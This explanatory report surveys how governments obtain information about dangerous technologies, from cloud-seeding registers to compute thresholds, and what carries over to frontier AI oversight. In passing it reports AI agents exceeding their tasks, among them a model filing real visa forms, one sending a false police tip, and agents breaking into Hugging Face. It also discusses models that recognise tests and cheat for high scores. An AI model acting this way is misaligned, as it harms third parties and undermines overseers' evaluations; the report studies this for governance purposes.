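# How governments have obtained information about dangerous technologies, and what could carry over to frontier AI

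## Why governments lack information about new technologies

Governments that oversee dangerous technologies depend on facts that other people hold. A boiler maker knows how thick its plates are, a drug company knows how the patients in its trials fared, and a bank knows which of its loans have gone bad. The officials responsible for public safety do not know these things until someone tells them or they go and look. Governments have created many ways to get this information, including compulsory registers, resident inspectors (officials who work permanently at the site they oversee), accident reports, treaty declarations and protection for informants.

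Governments now have the same information gap with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few firms that develop them. In October 2026 one of those firms, Anthropic, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model had instructions to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

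Governments sometimes lack information about a technology because the firm that makes it lacks that information too. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. A duty to report what it knew would have produced no report for the first two months, because Anthropic did not yet know about the tip.

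Telling can also cost a firm a good deal. A candid report, Hoefer points out, may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Customers may leave, and rivals may learn from the technical details. Suppose a firm looks only to its own interest. It will report a failure when the cost of reporting, R, is smaller than the chance p that the failure comes out anyway, multiplied by the cost C of having kept silent:

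R < p × C

Real firms are less single-minded than this, and some of their employees care a great deal about safety. Still, the inequality shows what a government can change. It can lower R by promising not to use a report against the firm that made it, raise p by sending inspectors or protecting whistleblowers, or raise C with fines, though even a heavy fine does little if p is close to zero.

The AI incidents of 2026 suggest that whether the public learns of such incidents depends a lot on luck. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of them only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company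 that hosts AI models, and California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### What a state may want to know

A government may want to know who is working on a technology, what it can do, what has gone wrong, and how well firms manage the risks. Each kind of information has a different source. Firms that buy chips, hire engineers and sell products leave traces, so a government can usually identify them, and a register can fill the gaps, as the US inventory of commercial chemicals does. Only tests show what a technology can do, which is why drug regulators require trials. Evidence of failures is in a firm's own logs, if it kept any, but somebody has to read them to notice it. Risk management is the hardest to see from outside because it consists more of habits and decisions than of events. Bank examiners judge it by reading files and questioning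 managers.

A government can know one of these things without knowing the others. In August 2026 the White House knew who the leading developers were, and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) describes its plan to test their models before release. But the White House still had to learn about the visa forms from Anthropic.

*Monitoring* is a government's ongoing collection of information about what firms or researchers are doing. *Disclosure* is a firm's or researcher's release of information to the government alone or to the public. Anthropic did both, notifying the State Department and publishing an account. *Knowledge-sharing* is the exchange of safety or technical knowledge among firms, researchers or governments. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes one example,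 a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information on security holes that AI systems have found. Firms can also share knowledge only with each other, in which case the government learns nothing from the exchange.

### The 2021 case for monitoring AI

The argument that governments should monitor AI systematically predates the current generation of models. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made it at length in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They began with facial recognition, deepfakes, biased software and video recommendations, all of which governments had been unprepared for. They argued that officials relied on convening experts for information, which was too slow and haphazard. Yet the field was openly producing plenty of data, including papers, benchmark scores and commercial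 products that anyone could test. Governments already used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but nobody was collecting equivalent data for AI.

Whittlestone and Clark base their proposal on a distinction between measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Their example is facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were occasional audits, but firms keep updating their systems, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously.

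They also wanted governments to follow research before it turned into products. Benchmark scores show which abilities are improving, and the inputs to research (computing power, data, money) may give even earlier warning. If AI for attacking computer systems advanced faster than AI for defending them, a government that tracked both could put money into defence. Outside researchers might do much of the work, but they wanted the state to set the objectives and keep the core data and tools, partly to train its own staff and partly because industry would otherwise be assessing its own work.

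Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, firms would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy harmful systems, policymakers would face unpleasant surprises and legislate in a hurry, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that suited its own commercial interests. Five years later, the second prediction looks right, since a run of AI break-ins in the summer of 2026 preceded a rush of federal statements and bills. The third is harder to judge. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, the firms hire their own external auditors, which resembles what the two feared, though an auditor paid by a firm may still be independent in practice.

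Whittlestone and Clark's proposal did not seek privileged access to companies. Governments would examine what a standard customer could buy, with a little confidential exchange about security threats. The lack of privileged access is harder to defend now, because the visa applications, the police tip and the Hugging Face break-in all came out of testing inside the firms, which customers cannot see. Clark worked for a firm that the scheme would have covered, so he had a possible conflict of interest, but in 2021 the harms that worried policymakers did mostly come from products already on sale.

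### AI information rules in December 2026

In January 2024, the United States began requiring certain AI developers to give the Commerce Department their safety test results before releasing their models, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department declined to say which companies had to comply. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the requirement within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Since then, the binding rules have come from the European Union and American states, while the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements.

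Some of these rules use a *reporting threshold*, the quantity above which reporting is mandatory. For AI, this quantity is usually *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

| Rule | Date | Coverage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Binding |
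| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in effect since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law by October 2026 | Frontier developers | Enacted |
| Federal order on model testing | June 2026 | Frontier models before public release | Voluntary |
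| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Six signatory firms | Voluntary; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force reporting demand | October 2026 | AI developers | Process unfinished; no known sanction |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced June 2026 | Frontier developers | Pending in the House, under revision |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists Illinois's safety audits among existing state laws. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the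 month, and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's new term for AI, is the oddest entry. In October it told developers to disclose incidents immediately and called this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays press accounts, found no mention of how compliance would be checked or how firms that stay silent would be penalized. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). As of 17 October, its leader was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In terms of the inequality above, the government has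 announced a large C without specifying it and has done little about p.

Congress may change this. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is now rewriting it and may go ahead without the other. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so it would have to be reintroduced in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

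Governments also keep information from companies. The White House did not publish its testing framework, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the firms it consulted were essentially working from memory. The framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

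### How others have chosen precedents

Several researchers have drawn lessons for AI from older technologies, and how far to trust those lessons depends partly on how they chose their cases. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already citing them. OpenAI's chief executive, for instance, had proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer also wanted cases that differed from one another. He concludes that the nuclear model may suit AI that threatens broad harm, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that a government can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain looks more like genetic engineering, and low-risk AI looks more like the internet.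 He advises caution about borrowing from encryption.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to take fame out of the choice. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, observed that researchers had largely selected earlier case studies by intuition, and searched all US federal agencies for which they could find data. They scored each agency on five measures:

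- intensiveness, the number of terms in its regulations that imply a legal restriction;
- expertise, the share of its staff with a doctorate or higher;
- enforcement, the size and number of its large fines since 2000 against companies now in the S&P 500;
- risk assessment, the number of times its regulations use terms for assessing risk;
- uncertainty assessment, the same count for terms about assessing uncertainty.

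A sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, gave no valid results and was dropped. The scores were rescaled linearly so that the lowest agency gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scored 1, the Federal Reserve came second with 0.54, and the average was 0.03. The EPA was also at or above the 95th percentile on all five remaining measures.

That is a striking margin, but three of the five measures count words, so an agency with a very large rulebook has an advantage. None of the five measures whether the agency finds out what it needs to know. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They present the ranking as a list of places to look and don't endorse any agency's approach. The five experts they interviewed largely shared the intuitions behind the ranking.

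Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that many uses of the analogy do not need a close match between the two technologies, because nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, shows what failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She is answering the usual objection that the technologies differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private firms develop. AI is also hard to detect, and people disagree about its risks. Her argument is a fair defence of reading nuclear history but a weaker one of copying a nuclear institution. Her sample also favours people who find the analogy useful, since she included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations from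 it.

A harder objection is that people remember the regimes that worked. If ten countries set up reporting schemes and one succeeded, later writers study that one, and may mistake a feature it shares with the other nine for a cause of its success. The literature does not cover only successes. Vermeer includes encryption as a warning, and Hatz discusses at length the Baruch Plan, a US proposal of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The bias seems to be towards famous cases more than successful ones, so schemes that ended quietly are still missed because they leave little to read. The IAPS search avoids choosing cases by outcome, but it covers only agencies that still have regulations in force, so it misses whatever the government abolished.

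The second half of the objection, that something else explains the success, is more damaging. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; Vermeer counts ten that ever acquired them. The obvious explanation, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, may be wrong. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread. If so, that shared interest may explain both the restraint and the treaty.

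The objection applies much more strongly to claims that a regime made a technology safer than to the narrower claim that a mechanism gave a government facts it did not have before. Historians can often check the narrower claim directly, by asking whether the reports arrived, whether they were true, and whether officials could have learned the same thing sooner from a newspaper. An evaluation of an older regime should start with whether it gave the government new information, and should treat claims about lives saved with much more caution.

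### Six tests for whether a precedent transfers

Even a mechanism that clearly worked may depend on something AI lacks. Most of the six tests below draw on the traits Vermeer compares and the differences Hatz lists, which overlap heavily. A precedent need not pass every test. For example, an accident-reporting scheme can work even if outsiders could not count the activity it covers.

1. **Can an outsider count the activity?** Vermeer finds that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical assets, and nuclear inspectors can indeed weigh uranium. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Chips are easier. Licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe show the Commerce Department approving nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Yet Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that the department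 tackled only in November. AI passes this test for the hardware, and fails it for much of what people do with the hardware.

2. **How many actors hold it?** An inspector can live at each of a few dozen reactors but not in every workshop with a lathe. Few companies train frontier models, though many more deploy them, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that Chinese open-source models trail the leaders by a modest distance at far lower cost. A precedent that relies on small numbers may fit the frontier today and miss the same abilities when they spread.

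3. **Do people agree on the harm, and can they measure it?** Everyone agrees that a crashed aeroplane is bad, and investigators can count crashes. The harms that people attribute to AI run from lost jobs to human extinction. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies offered a partial way round the disagreement. Their voluntary guidance, as Hoefer describes it, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the firm suffers. Officials can count such events without first settling how dangerous AI is.

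4. **Does one firm's failure hurt its rivals?** After the Three Mile Island accident American nuclear operators had reason to police each other, since another accident anywhere could have closed them all. AI firms feel some of this. The task force answered Anthropic's visa episode with a warning that Stan quotes as addressed to "all SI companies". But a customer who loses faith in one chatbot can switch to another the same afternoon, so a rival's embarrassment may also be good for business.

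5. **How fast does the monitored quantity change?** A boiler inspected in spring is much the same boiler in autumn. AP's account of the past two years goes from chatbots that looked things up to models that solve long problems on their own and break into other companies' systems. A threshold in FLOP, once written into a statute, stays put while developers learn to get more from each operation. Annual reports, which suit a chemical plant, could describe a model that its maker has already replaced.

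6. **Can the thing under test tell that someone is testing it?** Steel cannot, and neither can a vaccine. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest older parallel: their software recognised the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust for as long as it lasted. There, engineers had written the trick on purpose. With AI it may arise without anyone intending it, because a language model reads the test and may find in it signs of what it is. Paul Christiano, until this year head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, sees a related problem in training. In the summary by Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano holds that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat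 more cleverly. Most older regimes could assume that a sample taken for testing behaved like the rest of the batch. For frontier AI a government would have to establish that before it relied on the result.

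## Registration duties and compulsory surveys

Officials can find out who is working on a technology by imposing a standing duty to register on everyone who does the activity, or by compelling selected firms to answer a questionnaire. Registration can reach people the government has never heard of, provided they know about the duty and obey it. With a questionnaire, officials can ask more specific questions, but only of firms they already know about. The United States has long used both methods, and in 2024 it used a survey power to build something close to a register of frontier AI.

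### The weather modification register

Since 1972, anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States has had to report it to the federal government. Most of these projects involve cloud seeding, in which an aircraft or a ground generator releases particles, often silver iodide, into clouds to produce rain or snow. The reports go to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department.

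The weather modification rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) cover individuals, companies, and state and local governments, but not people working solely for the federal government. Farmers who use fans against frost and people who perform religious ceremonies to change the weather are also exempt. At least ten days before starting, the operator must name itself and its sponsor, state the purpose, map the target area, describe the equipment and chemicals, and answer questions about safety procedures. Within 45 days of finishing, it must report how many days it operated, how many hours each type of apparatus ran, and how much of each chemical it released. If the project is still running on 1 January, the operator must file an interim report. Anyone who knowingly and willfully violates the rules can be fined up to $10,000.

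Reporting takes very little time. In its 2024 *Weather Modification Activities Reports*, NOAA estimated that 30 respondents would spend a combined 50 hours a year on the forms. The register also produced a national record quickly. *Weather Modification Activity Reports*, by Charak and PiGiulian, summarised the filings from its first 14 months.

Half a century later the data are poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in February 2026 that NOAA was not fully meeting its duty to maintain and share the reports. The database holds more than 1,000 reports, and GAO's Karen Howard told KNPR (2026) that the vast majority had missing or incorrect information. Her team also compared the database with state records and found that many reports had never reached NOAA, according to Boise State Public Radio's *The GAO says better data should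 be kept about weather modification efforts* (2026). Agri-Pulse's *Feds need to improve monitoring of cloud seeding, GAO says* notes that NOAA had no written guidance for handling the records.

The inequality R < p × C explains only part of this. The burden of filing, R, is about an hour's work, plus whatever a rival might learn about an operator's seeding flares. The chance of getting caught, p, seems close to zero. But the inequality assumes that the operator knows about the duty, and an earlier GAO report on cloud seeding listed lack of awareness among the likely reasons for not filing. A bigger fine would not make operators aware of the duty or stop an agency from accepting half-empty forms.

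NOAA did have a way to find those who failed to file. The same regulations require sellers of weather modification equipment to record who bought it, how much and when, and to hand over information on request. An official could check the buyers against the reports filed. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare developers' filings with records kept by chip sellers and cloud providers.

The wording of the rules has aged better than the data. The 1976 list of covered activities already included releasing gases or aerosols to change how the Earth or its clouds exchange solar radiation, which describes solar geoengineering. But the questions on the form still suit cloud seeding, and NOAA has sought public comment on a petition to extend and clarify the rules for private attempts to cool the planet. Filing with a federal office also doesn't guarantee that local residents hear about an activity.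 The House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Request NOAA Briefing on Marine Cloud Brightening and Geoengineering Oversight* describes a University of Washington experiment that the university had reportedly told NOAA about. The committee was still concerned about how the local community had learned of it.

### Dangerous pathogens: transfers first, possession later

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he telephoned to complain that the vials were slow to arrive. Investigators found the vials unopened in his car. No federal law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so prosecutors charged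 him with fraud.

Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers. From 1997, laboratories that shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and document each shipment. This closed the route Harris had used, but a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped it still did not have to register.

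When letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, the FBI had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. A law of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use. Laboratories now register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, the FBI screens the people who will have access, and inspectors visit. A little over 200 institutions are registered.

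The select agent register is much more demanding than the weather register, and it probably gives officials a good picture of the legitimate laboratories. However, it misses materials that laboratories have forgotten they own. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found decades-old vials of smallpox. The register also doesn't show what authorised people intend to do. The FBI eventually attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators with a complete register in 2001 would have identified his workplace much sooner, but the register would have listed him as a legitimate user.

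The shift from registering transfers to registering possession is most relevant to AI. A developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside the company resembles a laboratory that kept anthrax but never shipped it, and a reporting duty that begins at public release would miss that developer. For this reason, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts internal use as deployment.

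The programme also lets a laboratory hold small amounts of a listed toxin without registering, because a toxin does not reproduce. It has no such exemption for bacteria and viruses, since a laboratory can grow many vials from one. A trained model is more like a bacterium, because its holder can copy the file. Officials can use a threshold on training compute to identify who made the original model, but not who holds copies.

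Applying any of this to AI would probably require new legislation. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laws the government could already use and judged the select agent statute unlikely to be one of them.

### Questionnaires with legal force

Compulsory surveys of business began in earnest with the Bureau of Corporations, which Congress created in 1903 at the urging of President Theodore Roosevelt. The bureau could subpoena companies engaged in interstate commerce, except railways and other carriers, and the president decided what to publish. Its best-known report, published in 1906, documented the secret railway rates that gave Standard Oil an advantage over its competitors. The Justice Department sued the company later that year, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. After an earlier inquiry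 into meatpacking, a judge threw out charges against individual packers because the law gave immunity to people who had supplied evidence to the bureau.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) absorbed the bureau in 1915 and took over its investigative role. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct and practices, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that sends the same questions to ten or more recipients needs clearance from the White House budget office, so the commission often writes to nine or fewer. This limit matters less for frontier AI, which has few developers, than for an industry with many companies.

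The FTC has used this power on AI firms at least twice. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. A staff report published a year later described the partners' equity stakes, revenue shares and commitments to spend investment money on the investor's own cloud. Much of that detail had not been public, so the orders gave the government new information. In September 2025 the commission sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots, asking among other things how they test for harm to children.

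Both inquiries were about competition and consumer protection, and neither was designed to find out what a company's next model could do. They were also slow by AI standards: a year passed between the first orders and the report, and an earlier study of social media and video streaming companies took nearly four years. In the 2024 survey of existing powers, Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC's authorities might help to track AI development but were unlikely to support licensing. A Senate measure described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, so the commission would no longer have to write a new questionnaire each time.

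### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the act, and presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. Bullock and colleagues report that the bureau had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

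President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, put this survey power to a new use. It told Commerce to require companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or showed an intent to do so, to report "on an ongoing basis" on:

- their training runs and the security around them;
- who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company protected them;
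- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's theoretical maximum speed was above 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the combined capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

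The 10²⁶ threshold was high for its time. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. But the order also covered models that companies had not yet built, so it could apply to the next generation during planning, before there was anything to test.

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary when collection began in January 2024, described it as a survey that required companies to tell the Commerce Department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety results. The department did not publish the questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it learned anything the companies had not already announced.

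In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster above the hardware threshold, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

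Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists had objected to the legal basis from the start. They argued that the Defense Production Act existed to increase production and gave no authority to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues, who cite a comment signed by twenty states among the challenges, find both arguments legally dubious. Their view is understandable, since section 705 is a power to gather information and a company that files a report may continue training. A stronger objection is that Commerce had mostly used the section for surveys of a particular industry at a particular time, so a court might have doubted that it supported a permanent duty to report. A court could also have considered constitutional limits on compelled information. No court ruled on any of these objections.

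The bureau had not finished its rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so no reporting requirement remained, and collection ended after less than a year.

The executive order's advantage was speed. Commerce was receiving reports three months after the order was signed, while Congress had passed nothing comparable by December 2026. But a successor can undo an order just as quickly. A final rule would have lasted longer, because an agency that repeals one normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. Even then, Congress could have struck down a rule completed so late in a presidency through a special procedure that requires only a simple majority. The statute was also temporary, since Congress had last renewed the Defense Production Act in 2019 with an expiry date of September 2025.

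The weather register looks surprisingly successful by comparison. It has survived ten presidents, despite its bad data, because a statute requires it. A statute does not make officials read the forms, but it keeps the duty in place so that somebody can later improve the forms. One part of Executive Order 14110 also survives in state law, since California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure.

The Trump administration has since relied on its own executive measures. Its June 2026 order on frontier AI is numbered 14409, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the resulting test framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force is formally set to last 120 days, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*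 reports that one of its committees is to develop "systemized notifications" from AI firms to the government. The task force can design such a system in that time, but another body will have to run it. Senators have discussed a more durable basis, and under a proposal described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new rules for AI.

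### How a compute threshold erodes

A better legal basis would not stop a threshold written in FLOP from going out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for some fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start then needs, after t years,

C(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. The results differ enormously:

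| Years after the threshold is set | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The rate in the last column is unlikely to hold for three years in a row. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak could perform 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations in about two weeks, and no public result comes close to training such a capable model with so little compute. But even at g = 3, a developer could reach the original capability after two years with about a ninth of the compute that triggers the duty.

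DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with far less computation than the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results competitive with the best American chatbots of the time on many benchmarks. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

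How much the erosion matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the government wants to know about every model that could help someone make a weapon, a fixed threshold misses more of them each year. Efficiency gains matter less if it only wants to follow the few firms at the frontier, because those firms mostly use the savings to train stronger models and so stay above the threshold. A fixed threshold may eventually cover too many firms, as chips get cheaper and ordinary companies begin to train with 10²⁶ operations.

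Regulators could lower the threshold by the same factor g each year, but they would need to know g, and estimates of it differ by a factor of 20. Each reduction would also cover more and smaller developers, including inefficient ones whose models are not dangerous. Chemical makers and holders of nuclear material also have to report above fixed quantities, and some firms have gamed the chemical thresholds. However, research done elsewhere does not make a kilogram of plutonium more potent each year.

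Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, describes two other sources of erosion. Inference scaling improves a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds no training compute. Distributed training spreads a run over several sites. This would have weakened the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 in particular. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, completes 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Two clusters half that size could do the same work in the same time if their operators could link them efficiently, and neither would be reportable as a cluster. The developer would still have to report the training run itself, but the government would be relying on the developer's honesty.

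### Money as a trigger, and reports on automated research

Some laws and proposals set thresholds based on money as well as compute. California reserves the heavier duties of SB 53 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is hard to misstate because accountants already audit it, and more efficient algorithms do not change its meaning. But revenue comes after the technology, sometimes years later. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 while it had no product to sell. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk for a company like Google, which earned most of its money from advertising before it trained its first language model.

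Research spending is closer to the activity that a government wants to watch, because it includes failed runs and experiments and begins before there is a product. The total matters more than the price of one run. DeepSeek, for example, put the final training of V3 at about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded its earlier research. But it is hard to decide what counts as research spending. If a data centre serves both customers and researchers, the company can divide its cost between them in several defensible ways.

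ARI's blueprint of August 2026 covers a developer only if it has both begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This exempts a university that rents a large cluster once, but it also excludes any developer that reaches a dangerous capability with less compute or money, and a firm is no longer covered once it drops below either threshold. The regulator would therefore have to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. That definition would measure danger better, but officials would have to test a model before they knew whether its developer had to report.

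In October the same group proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The group wanted to show Washington more of AI's role in developing new models while the federal task force was still shaping its relationship with the companies, according to DiMolfetta (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). If AI does more of the research, progress may speed up and g may rise with it, which would make any fixed threshold outdated sooner.

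The August blueprint had already set out a design for such reports, borrowed from securities law. Listed companies in the United States file quarterly accounts and report major events within four business days. A covered AI developer would report on the automation of its research in the same way. It would disclose the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI output that a human examines. It would also assess whether reviewers receive output slowly enough to check it. The company's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours its AI replaces, would only supplement these figures. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful filing alone, which keeps R low.

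Shares of compute can mislead. Suppose a firm devotes 10% of 10²⁷ FLOP to autonomous research in one quarter and 8% of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the next. The share has fallen, but the autonomous work has grown from 1 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator would need the totals as well. The regulator would also have to check what firms call autonomous, since an engineer who approves everything without reading it could make automated work look supervised. The sampling rates are meant to expose this, but they can do so only if someone compares them with the firm's internal records, which the blueprint lets the regulator examine when a filing looks wrong.

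Supporters of these reports disagree about who should read them. ARI would keep the filings confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for transparency legislation in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It generally prefers public disclosure, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reports, and would reserve only particularly sensitive material for the government. Confidentiality should make firms more willing to give commercially valuable detail, but it also leaves the checking to the agency that receives the filings. For decades NOAA did not check even a register that was open to the public. Some of the groundwork can be done without a law. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, 2026) recommends that companies and outside organisations start tracking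 automation metrics now, with government support, so that firms would already have records to report from if Congress created a duty.

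## Submitting evidence to the state before release

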